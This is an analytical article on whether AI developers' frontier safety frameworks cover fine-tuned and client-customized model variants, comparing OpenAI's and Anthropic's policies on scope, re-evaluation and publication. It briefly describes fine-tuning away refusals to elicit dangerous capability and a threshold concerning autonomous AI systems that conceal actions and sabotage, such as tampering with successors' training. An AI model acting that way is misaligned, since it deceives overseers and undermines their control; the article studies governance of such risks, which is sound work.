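# Whether frontier safety frameworks cover customized client versions of models

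## Customized models and the policies that might govern them

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and which protections it must have ready before people use the models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's framework by the research institute GovAI.

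AI developers also customize models for clients. For example, a security agency may want a model that will discuss espionage, or a law firm may want one that knows the case law. A client variant is a version that the developer has trained further or reconfigured for one client or a closed group of clients, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov models for US national security customers. The parent model is the general model that the variant started from. A specialized variant serves a whole field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and the developer offers it to many vetted customers.

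A developer's statement that its framework covers "our models" doesn't settle whether the framework applies to client variants, partly because it is unclear what counts as a model. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports that customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models through the company's fine-tuning service by April 2024. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks.) No company could run a full risk assessment on each of these customer-trained models, so "our models" has to mean some smaller set, and a client needs to know which models that set includes.

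A framework can also cover a variant without anyone testing it. The developer may rely on an inherited assessment, which applies a finding from tests of the parent model to the variant. This is sometimes sensible. For example, extra training in polite customer-service replies is unlikely to teach a model virology. Relying on the parent's assessment would be much harder to justify if the extra training used a virology laboratory's data.

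### How a frontier safety framework works

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of practices published just before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, already sets out the basic logic of frontier safety frameworks. A company decides in advance which findings would be alarming, commits to specific protections for each, and prepares to pause if the protections are not ready. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which describes how the company meets Californian and European law, illustrates these steps in order.

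Whether a framework covers a customized model depends first on its scope clause, which lists the models or deployments to which the framework applies. OpenAI (2026) defines its scope with two legal categories, "frontier models" under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and general-purpose models with "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act. Under OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), scope depends on whether a deployment could plausibly reach a danger level that existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI (2026) calls the older policy the foundation of its approach, and in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting that policy, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. One developer can therefore have two policies in force with different scopes, and a client variant could in principle fall under only one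 of them.

For a model in scope, the developer runs capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, not whether it will agree to. A model that refuses well can look harmless in a naive test, so evaluators try to get past the refusals. METR explains that they can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, or fine-tune it on the relevant tasks and see how good it gets. This is called elicitation, and seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain a commitment to it. OpenAI runs scalable evaluations that measure proxies for dangerous ability, then weighs other evidence, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and outside evaluations. It treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to draw ability out of the model, including by fine-tuning. Client variants are therefore awkward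 for a framework to cover, because the customization may amount to elicitation that the parent model's evaluators never tried.

The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. A model reaches tier 2 if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI describes the decision about whether a model has reached a tier as a holistic judgment, so a test score alone does not determine it.

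Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists safeguards, or measures to keep a capability from causing harm, for systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to maintain classifier guards (automated filters on the model's use), red-teaming, bug bounties and security controls. The list also includes access controls that give trusted users exemptions from the filters. A framework can therefore let some customers face fewer restrictions than the public does.

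OpenAI then decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and does not deploy the model without further measures if it isn't. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. A justification that relies on the parent model's refusals and on OpenAI's monitoring would seem to need to be reviewed again for any variant that lacks them.

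OpenAI records its findings in a model report and, as the last step, publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". A system card is a developer's public report on the safety testing of a release. It is unclear whether delivery to a single client counts as a launch.

Models also change after release, so a framework needs a re-assessment trigger, the condition under which the developer must evaluate a model again. In 2023, the UK government suggested that new risk assessments "could be carried out in cases of fine-tuning" or other changes that might make a model more dangerous, such as access to tools. Companies have since written their own triggers, and METR found provisions on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of the twelve frameworks.

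### Ways of customizing a model

Customizing a model can involve anything from a paragraph of instructions to months of training. The important distinction for a framework is whether this work changes the model's capabilities, its willingness to help, or the setting in which the safeguards operate.

The lightest form of customization consists of instructions and settings. The client or the developer writes standing instructions, connects the model to the client's documents and tools, and decides who may use it. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change. Instructions can make a model somewhat more or less forthcoming, but the larger change is often in the conditions of its use. In June 2026 OpenAI was working with enterprise customers on "customer-operated safety controls" and on access matched to a customer's risk, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets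 better at cybersecurity* (2026). If the customer operates the controls, a different party oversees the same model. The tier 3 definition above is based on what the model can do with equipment attached, so connecting it to a laboratory robot could affect whether it meets a threshold, even without further training.

A developer can also relax refusals, either by training the model to answer requests that the general version declines or by lifting a filter for one client. This mainly changes which requests the model answers. Its underlying ability should be about the same, so an inherited assessment seems most reliable in this case, provided the developer tested the parent model with its refusals removed. The text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR reproduces calls for tests on a version with a negligible rate of safety-based refusals. After such testing, the capability finding carries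 over fairly well, but any finding that the parent's refusals withstand attempts at misuse does not.

Fine-tuning through a service changes the model's weights, and the customer chooses the training material. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. The job site Indeed used it to improve the explanations that accompany job recommendations, and shortened its prompts by 80%. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a later variety, in which the customer supplies a grader, a program that scores each candidate answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both the model's ability at the task and its willingness to do it can change, and the developer may know little about the customer's aims. Some frameworks treat this as a hazard. Amazon, in METR's excerpts, writes that it trains models to withstand malicious fine-tuning by customers, and NVIDIA plans limits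 on at-will fine-tuning in its own customization tool.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on, so their number will fall slowly.

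Fine-tuning by the developer's own staff goes further. OpenAI offered it in 2024 for clients who needed larger-scale methods than the service allowed. For example, it spent several weeks with SK Telecom, a South Korean operator with over 30 million subscribers, fine-tuning GPT-4 for telecom conversations in Korean. The companies reported a 35% improvement in the quality of conversation summaries and a 33% improvement in recognizing what a caller wanted. Such fine-tuning can change the same three things as the service, probably by more. But the developer's staff handle the data and know the purpose, so the developer is well placed to test the result.

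Continued pretraining is the most extensive form of customization. The developer trains the model on a very large body of new material to add knowledge (OpenAI speaks of "mid-training"). According to OpenAI, Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, first tried fine-tuning through public interfaces and a document-retrieval system, but ran into limits with both. OpenAI then altered every step of the training process and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of data. Factual responses rose by 83%, and lawyers preferred the new model's output to GPT-4's 97% of the time. An evaluation of the parent model is the weakest guide in a case like this, because the training is meant to add knowledge that the parent lacked.

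All these figures measure how useful the models were to the clients. The 2024 announcement contains no results on dangerous capabilities for either SK Telecom's or Harvey's model, and there is little reason to expect any for models customized for Korean call centres and American case law. The amount of training is also a poor measure of risk. Removing one filter from a model that already has extensive chemistry knowledge could add more risk than training a model on 10 billion tokens of court opinions.

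### Scope, re-evaluation and publication

We can split the question of whether a framework covers a customized model into three. Does the framework's scope clause cover the variant? Does the developer evaluate the variant again? Does the developer publish the results? People tend to take a yes to one as a yes to all three, but the answers can easily differ, as the example of an invented client illustrates.

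Suppose a drug company orders a chemistry variant of a leading model. It provides ten years of laboratory notebooks, including the failed experiments, for continued pretraining. It wants the model to plan routes to new compounds and to discuss toxic substances without refusing. It also wants to keep the usage logs on its own servers to protect trade secrets. The order would therefore affect the model's capability, its willingness to help and the setting in which it is used.

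Whether a framework covers a customized model depends on how its scope clause is worded. If the clause covers every frontier model that the developer deploys externally, the developer has to decide whether the customized version is a new model or a private copy of one already covered. If the clause covers a variant only once it has become significantly more capable, the rule is circular, because the best way to detect that increase is a capability evaluation, which the framework requires only for models in scope. In practice, someone at the company forecasts whether the variant will be significantly more capable.

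If the variant is in scope, the developer may still decline to test it again. It might reason that the parent fell well short of the chemical weapons threshold even with refusals off, and that the notebooks are about ordinary medicines. But skill at planning syntheses and working out why a reaction failed is useful beyond medicines. OpenAI's own illustrations of tier 2 include detailed information that makes for "accurate and successful troubleshooting", and a decade of failed experiments is good training for that. The variant may still fall below the threshold, but the parent's result is no longer enough to show that it does.

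If the parent had already crossed the threshold, however, another capability test would add less, because everybody agrees that the model is dangerous in the wrong hands. The parent was acceptable because of its safeguards, and the drug company has asked the developer to remove two of them, the refusals and the developer's access to the logs. The re-assessment should therefore examine whether vetting the company's chemists, plus any monitoring the company does itself, makes up for the loss.

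Publishing the results is a further step. The developer might run the full set of chemistry evaluations on the variant and keep the results private, because the contract is confidential or because the results would be useful to people who want to cause harm. It might test a variant that its framework does not cover because a cautious team had the tools available. Or it might run no new evaluations. In all three cases, someone outside the company would see a system card for the parent model and no document about the variant.

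### What outsiders can see

Most of the available evidence on client variants comes from public policies, laws, system cards and announcements. Internal reviews rarely become public, and the frameworks allow for that. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, but redacts them to protect details about, for example, its training methods and the "organizations with whom we work". A report on a client variant would consist largely of those details. Developers share other findings without publishing them. In 2023, the UK government described developers sharing different information with governments, other companies, independent third parties and the public. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by METR, some staff saw fuller reports than outsiders did.

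The lack of a published report is therefore little evidence that a developer did not test a client variant. A stronger inference would require knowing how often developers test such variants without disclosing it, and there is no public figure for that. Confidentiality can explain why no report was published, but it is not evidence that a test took place. A missing report is more informative when the developer has committed to publishing one for that kind of release. In that case, the developer has either missed its commitment or regards the variant as outside the commitment's terms, and the wording of the policy can help show which.

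## What OpenAI's policies say about fine-tuned models

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published on April 15, 2025, appears to still be in force. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would change the framework to cover safeguards "across training and deployment", but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave no date for a new text. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the plan as a rewrite of the company's main security document. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the Astra model under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists posts from October 7 to November 9, 2026, and none of them is a new Preparedness Framework.

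In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the higher of its two capability thresholds. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity before OpenAI updated it. Version 2 therefore still determines which customized models OpenAI must assess, although the company wrote it with weaker models in mind. The update may not change much for clients. The August announcement is mostly about dangers inside OpenAI's own training and testing environments, and it does not mention client variants.

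### The 2023 promise to test fine-tuned versions

The first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) labelled a beta, was much more explicit about fine-tuning. OpenAI promised to rate its models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. To rate a model before safeguards, evaluators would test the base model with carefully written prompts. They would also test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". A misuse vector is a route to harm, such as using a model to work out how to grow a pathogen.

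The fine-tuned versions in this passage were for testing and would never have gone to clients. For biology, evaluators might train the model on virology problems until it stopped improving, leave out anything that made it refuse, and then run the evaluation to estimate the worst that a determined person could get out of it. OpenAI's reason, given in the same document, was that fine-tuning or tailored prompts may bring out more ability in a particular field than the general model shows.

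The promise did not cover client variants, but it would have helped with them indirectly. If specialists had tried to make a model as good as possible at weapons biology and it had still fallen short of the threshold, a customer-service variant of the same parent would almost certainly fall short too, and OpenAI could rely on an inherited assessment with some confidence. The inference is weaker if the client has data that the evaluators lack. The drug company in the earlier example, with its ten years of unpublished notebooks, might produce a model that is better at chemistry than OpenAI's test version.

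Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would also repeat its evaluations as often as necessary to catch "any non-trivial capability change", including whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Fine-tuning for a client would hardly ever double effective compute, but it could easily cause a non-trivial capability change in one field. OpenAI did not say whether such a change in one client's copy would require new evaluations.

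OpenAI would deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and it noted that limiting deployment to trusted parties might be one such safeguard.

### The scope clause of version 2

Version 2 replaced the four levels with two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development.

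OpenAI also added an explicit scope clause in section 3.2, which applies the framework to any "new or updated deployment" with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on a particular deployment. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk.

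The clause applies to deployments, so it matters less whether a client variant counts as a separate model. Delivering a variant to a client is a new deployment on any ordinary reading. OpenAI must then determine whether the variant could plausibly reach a threshold and, if so, whether it has already addressed the resulting risk. Even a very capable variant can therefore require no new assessment under the framework if an earlier Safeguards Report still applies to it.

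OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally
- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks with some independence, that substantially extends the frontier of capability
- any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model, such as "enabling finetuning" or releasing the weights, that makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable
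- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with unexpectedly significant increases in capability.

A client variant could match the example about deployment conditions if OpenAI had turned off a filter for the client. It could match the example about incremental updates if the extra training had produced an unexpectedly large gain in capability. But a client pays for continued pretraining because it expects the model to improve, and a large gain that was fully expected would not match that example. The variant could still meet the general test, since the list of examples is only illustrative.

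OpenAI also has considerable discretion over which models count as "frontier". In April 2025, the month it published version 2, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not "frontier". If OpenAI could omit the card for a general model for developers, it could presumably do the same for a variant of an older model built for one insurance company. The missing card does not show what testing OpenAI did on GPT-4.1. OpenAI has since seemed more willing to publish this kind of documentation. Its safety posts for October 2026 include an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra.

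When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of this internal committee. The committee also recommends whether to deploy a model, but leadership makes that decision and can do so without the committee. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. Whether the framework covers a client variant may therefore depend on one judgment by people inside the company, and the client would have no obvious way to learn what they decided.

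OpenAI is even less likely to publish its results for a model customized for a single client. It promises to publish results for "major deployments", and it may redact them to protect intellectual property or safety. A single-client model is probably not a major deployment in this sense, so OpenAI could keep the results private and still follow its policy.

#### Harms without a threshold

A variant comes into scope by approaching a threshold, so coverage also depends on which areas have thresholds. Version 2 sets them for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion, arguing that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions. thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* calls this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Under version 2, a variant could not come into scope for being persuasive,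 even if OpenAI had trained it to be as persuasive as possible. OpenAI's separate rules against using its products for political campaigning would still prohibit some of the worst uses.

OpenAI also dropped its thresholds for nuclear and radiological capabilities, which affects client variants more directly. The company says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If a model proves to have dangerous nuclear or radiological abilities, OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. That seems reasonable for a public chatbot, but a client such as a security agency could supply classified material for fine-tuning, and version 2 has no nuclear threshold against which to measure the result. The agency and OpenAI would have to work out an assessment between themselves.

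### One fine-tuning service or thousands of models

OpenAI lists "enabling finetuning" as a change in deployment conditions. This suggests that it makes one assessment of the decision to let customers train a given model, and that the assessment covers every model they make from it. The general wording of section 3.2 also allows each resulting model to count as a new deployment, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have meant to assess hundreds of thousands of models one by one.

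If there is only one assessment, the evaluators need to estimate the most dangerous model that any customer could produce through the service, and the obvious way to do that is to fine-tune the model themselves. Version 2 partly supports this approach. OpenAI says that its tests should approximate what an expected attacker could extract, and that evaluators should adjust their methods to the attacker's level of access. Its example is fine-tuning a model whose weights it is about to release.

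Customers of a fine-tuning service have some of the same access because they choose the training data, although OpenAI can inspect that data and monitor how the finished model is used. By OpenAI's reasoning, evaluators should therefore test fine-tuned versions before the company opens such a service, preferably with training data designed to get past its checks, but Version 2 does not state this explicitly.

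OpenAI can also limit who can fine-tune. An appendix to version 2 lists fine-tuning access among the privileges that may vary by customer, along with identity checks and "trusted customer relationships". A service too risky for the public might be acceptable for a small group of vetted companies.

This approach makes sense for models that customers train themselves, but less so for a variant that OpenAI's staff spend several weeks building for one client, since there are few of these and the staff know what each one is for. Such variants may also become a larger share of new fine-tuned models as OpenAI closes its self-serve platform. The passage in version 2 most relevant to them is a footnote.

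### Footnote 6 and parents that crossed the High threshold

Footnote 6 concerns models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores with lower-precision weights). If OpenAI has found that the parent model does not cross a High threshold, these models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has significantly increased.

This is sensible for most custom work. Running biological weapons tests on a model trained to summarize Korean phone calls, for example, would waste effort. The exception is weak because OpenAI does not commit to looking for reasons to expect a significant increase. Staff can judge from the training data and the project's purpose whether one is likely, and if they wrongly decide it is not, they will not run the tests that could reveal the mistake.

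The scope of the footnote's exemption is also not quite clear. "Safety measures" would normally mean safeguards, in which case OpenAI might still have to evaluate the variant. But the footnote is in the section on which models to test, so OpenAI probably meant that these variants ordinarily need no new evaluations either.

When OpenAI wrote the footnote, it applied to nearly every model the company had. Version 2 states that even OpenAI's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. That changed within months, and OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025 and in cybersecurity since February 2026. *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a brief Bloomberg report from December, noted that the company was already assuming its new models could pose a high risk. According to Help Net Security's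 *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI took the same approach to Astra as it had to biology in 2025.

OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it has, because it cannot rule this out. Footnote 6 shouldn't apply to variants of such a model, because the footnote requires a finding that the parent did not cross the threshold, and OpenAI has not made that finding.

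OpenAI's footnote does not address variants of parents that did cross High, so it neither exempts them nor requires a full assessment of each one. The general test in section 3.2 applies instead. A variant of a High parent has a plausible chance of being High itself, since fine-tuning is unlikely to remove most of the parent's capabilities. The requirements for a variant therefore depend almost entirely on whether the existing Safeguards Report still fits it.

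Suppose a bank orders a variant that runs on OpenAI's servers, with the same refusals, filters and monitoring as the parent. The parent's Safeguards Report probably addresses the risk, so OpenAI can deliver the variant without a new assessment. Version 2 allows OpenAI to argue that a deployment is safe because the model will not give dangerous help, because monitors will catch misuse in time, or because the users are trustworthy. The drug company's variant lacks the refusals and the logs, so OpenAI would have to rely mostly on trusting the company's chemists. It would therefore need a new Safeguards Report, and the variant would be in scope.

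A variant built on a High model also starts closer to the Critical threshold. In chemistry or biology, extra training and a connection to laboratory equipment might give the variant a plausible chance of reaching it. A Safeguards Report written for a High model would not cover that risk, even if every safeguard in it still worked. This matters for models such as GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialized variant for biology. The situation is different in cybersecurity, where a variant of Astra starts from a parent that is already Critical.

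A parent can be High in one area and not in another. The footnote refers to "a High capability threshold", so OpenAI could apply it area by area. A model that is High in biology but not in AI self-improvement might then have variants that need no new self-improvement tests. This seems a fair reading, but it means that to tell whether the footnote applies, we need to know what the client's training was for as well as where the parent is High.

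### Steven Adler's criticisms

According to Fortune (2025), several experts praised version 2 for its clearer risk categories and stronger emphasis on emerging threats when it appeared, while others had concerns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI would no longer test fine-tuned, task-specific versions of its models, and that the change log in version 2 did not mention that this commitment had been dropped. He accepted that people can disagree about whether such tests are necessary.

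Adler is right about the change log. None of its twelve entries mentions fine-tuned test versions. In the closest one, OpenAI promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's capabilities and refers to a range of techniques, which a reader would naturally take for an improvement. The log does list some reductions. One entry gives safety drills a lower priority, and another drops repeat capability evaluations on the model with its safeguards on, a practice OpenAI calls "flawed". Perhaps OpenAI thought that its new language on techniques included the old promise, but it could easily have said so.

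His complaint about the tests themselves is harder to judge, because OpenAI kept part of its 2023 promise. Under version 2, evaluators still use a variant of the model that almost never refuses, which they may have to train separately. But OpenAI dropped the general commitment to train the test variant to be better at the dangerous task. Testing a variant without refusals shows what the model can already do, but not what it could learn from further training, such as training on virology. We need to know what it could learn to assess client variants, because clients are paying for the model to learn something.

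OpenAI's reasons for not testing fine-tuned versions of every model have to be inferred from version 2. Attackers who can reach a model only through a chat window can't fine-tune it, so testing a fine-tuned version would overstate the danger. OpenAI also says that it now releases models more often and needs automated evaluations that can keep up. Training a separate expert version for each area of risk would be slow. These reasons are decent, but they are much less convincing for models that customers could fine-tune, and OpenAI was running a fine-tuning service when it published version 2.

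OpenAI can still run the tests under version 2, and may do so, but outsiders can no longer point to a general promise that it will. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, came to a similar view of the sections on safeguards. It found the new structure more sensible than the old one but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because those sections generally don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be. OpenAI's announcement of version 2, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), had advertised "stronger requirements" on this point, the meaning of sufficiently minimizing a risk.

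### The Frontier Governance Framework of 2026

OpenAI's other policy, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, takes its scope from Californian and European law. The legal definitions depend partly on compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

A compute threshold prevents OpenAI from simply deciding that a model is not "frontier". But it is a poor way to distinguish between fine-tuned variants, because fine-tuning takes very little computation whether the data is a few thousand virology protocols or a few thousand emails. Whether a variant inherits its parent model's compute total depends on the EU's Code of Practice and California's act, so a client cannot determine from the framework alone whether its model is in scope.

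The newer Frontier Governance Framework does cover smaller disasters, including risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Under the Preparedness Framework, a harm counts as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A chemistry variant that could contribute to one serious poisoning, but not to a national catastrophe, might therefore matter only under the newer policy. That policy also brings back persuasion, now called harmful manipulation. But OpenAI calls its work on this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after deployment may address it better than evaluations beforehand.

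The framework's processes apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases. A client is outside the company, so a model deployed to a client seems to count as external even if only thirty people can use it. The framework has no exemption for small or confidential deployments.

The closest that either of OpenAI's current policies comes to requiring re-assessment of customized models is a passage about keeping reports up to date. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting a model's risks, it will do a new risk assessment and update its report on the model. One of its examples is a material change in capabilities "through further post-training". Post-training is training after the initial pretraining, so it would include fine-tuning.

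The commitment applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act, so it might not cover a variant that OpenAI supplies solely to an American agency. It is also unclear about variants ordered by clients, because the parent model does not change and its report is still accurate. The framework does not settle whether such a variant is a separate model that needs its own report or a version of the parent, in which case OpenAI should record the change in the parent's report. A company in a hurry could use this uncertainty to avoid both writing a new report and updating the old one.

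OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU code. This schedule might catch gradual drift in a general model, but it is less useful for a client variant, which could be in use for months before the next check.

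"Light touch" evaluations look more promising for client variants. These are shorter tests that OpenAI may run between full assessments, for instance when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. OpenAI could use an automated set of chemistry questions to check whether the drug company's model had improved enough to need a full assessment, instead of relying on someone's forecast. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" conduct such tests, and it does not mention client variants as a reason to run them.

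The Frontier Governance Framework also has a stricter rule about its own revision. OpenAI must record material changes and the reasons for them in a change log, and publish the log within 30 days. If such a rule had covered the Preparedness Framework in 2025, OpenAI would have had to explain why it dropped the promise to test fine-tuned versions, at least if it considered the change material. The rule does not cover the Preparedness Framework, so it does not require OpenAI to explain its changes when it publishes the rewrite.

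## What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers' policies say

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has two policies in force. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while its Frontier Compliance Framework describes how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and other legal requirements. To understand how the policies apply to its model, a client has to check which models they cover, what prompts a new assessment, whether they mention fine-tuned or client versions, and whether trusted clients may have weaker safeguards and who approves that.

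Anthropic has issued five versions of its voluntary safety framework since February 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8 and is listed first in METR's *Published company policies*. It has no rule on fine-tuned models or client variants, so we have to infer how it treats them from the rules Anthropic wrote for its general models.

### Public, internal and client models

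Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months. Under the scope clause, each report covers "all publicly deployed models" on a chosen date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers an internal model if the risks from misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report.

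A model built for one security agency is hard to classify under this scheme. It isn't internal, because people outside Anthropic use it, but it isn't available to the general public either. The model is in scope if "publicly deployed" means deployed outside Anthropic, but not if the phrase means available to the public.

There is some evidence for the wider meaning. In a February 2026 entry in its log of policy updates, Anthropic described the new reports as quantifying risk across "all our deployed models", without the word "publicly". It would also be odd for a company to report on its public models and its riskiest internal ones but leave out everything it delivers under contract. But Anthropic does not define the term, and a one-line summary is weak evidence about the policy's wording. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, makes judgment calls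 on how to interpret it and would probably decide this question.

The rule on internal models would rarely apply to the variant during development, because it concerns misalignment and automated research but not chemical or biological weapons. The drug company's chemistry variant could become much better at planning syntheses inside Anthropic without that improvement bringing it under the rule.

Developers can also customize a model without changing its weights, for example by giving it tools. Anthropic defines its danger thresholds in terms of "AI systems", which could include a model plus its tools, but it defines the scope of its reports in terms of models. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says it is developing specialized agents and multi-agent systems with two research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. If these agents run on a public Claude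 model, the model is in scope, and a thorough report would consider what it can do with a laboratory's tools attached. However, the scope clause does not require a separate assessment of the finished agent. OpenAI's scope clause does mention some agentic systems.

Being in scope also has milder consequences than it used to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the February rewrite, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.4, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may take the lead. It still plans to maintain specific protections against chemical and biological weapons, but for the remaining risk it mostly promises to explain whether the benefits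 justify it. Anthropic might therefore be able to deliver a client variant that turned out to be dangerous if it published an explanation, when the old policy could have prohibited delivery.

### Thresholds that depend on the client

The thresholds in version 3.4 are for "capability or usage", and usage matters for customized models. One threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. The worry is that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors, and writes that it may later apply to systems "deployed within government and other high-stakes settings".

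A client can therefore bring a model closer to this threshold without further training. Suppose a ministry connects an ordinary Claude model to its personnel records and payment system, and lets it work overnight without supervision. The model's abilities have not changed since its last evaluation, but the ministry now relies on it and has given it access to these systems. An assessment carried over from the original model would be a poor guide here, even though the weights are identical, because Anthropic made it for a different setting.

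Another threshold concerns systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. A government or large company might order a customized version for several of these fields. For now, Anthropic focuses its evaluations on AI research because it considers that the field where such abilities are most likely to appear and easiest to measure. This is reasonable for general models, but a version trained on a weapons laboratory's archive might be strongest in weapons development, which is outside the evaluations' current focus.

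The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are more relevant to a biotechnology client. The lower one concerns help for people with basic technical training. A model reaches the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon with effects comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Anthropic means specialists who number in the hundreds worldwide. A general model might gain such expertise as a side effect of ordinary training, but a biotechnology company with rare expertise may be paying Anthropic to add some of it deliberately, although most of what such companies know has nothing to do with weapons.

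Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, fitted state clients more directly because it added a threshold for capabilities that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. In version 3.4, the example for the higher threshold is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities. A state programme could match that description, but the policy no longer refers specifically to state programmes.

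Version 3.4 has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, nuclear weapons or radiological weapons, but the Frontier Compliance Framework covers all three. When Anthropic published the framework in December 2025, it said the framework also covers sabotage and loss of control, and includes a tiered system for rating capabilities against each risk. The company's July 2026 summary adds harmful manipulation. A security agency that wants a variant for finding software vulnerabilities, or one trained on nuclear material, should therefore start with the compliance framework. OpenAI, by contrast, puts its cybersecurity threshold in its voluntary policy.

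The compliance framework applies to Anthropic's "frontier models", and whether a client variant is one depends largely on the legal definition. An agency's cyber variant could fall outside both this framework and the voluntary policy. It might be too small a modification to count as a new frontier model under the law, and the voluntary policy has no cyber threshold.

### What prompts Anthropic to look again

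Anthropic's policy used to set numerical triggers for evaluating models. The first version required evaluations every three months. Version 2.0, from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", which include fine-tuning and better methods for eliciting a finished model's abilities.

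Anthropic explained the longer interval between evaluations in its first-year review. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late and found that a three-month cycle made teams hurry. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models' capabilities was low. But a developer that had trouble properly testing its few flagship models every three months could not have fully assessed each client variant.

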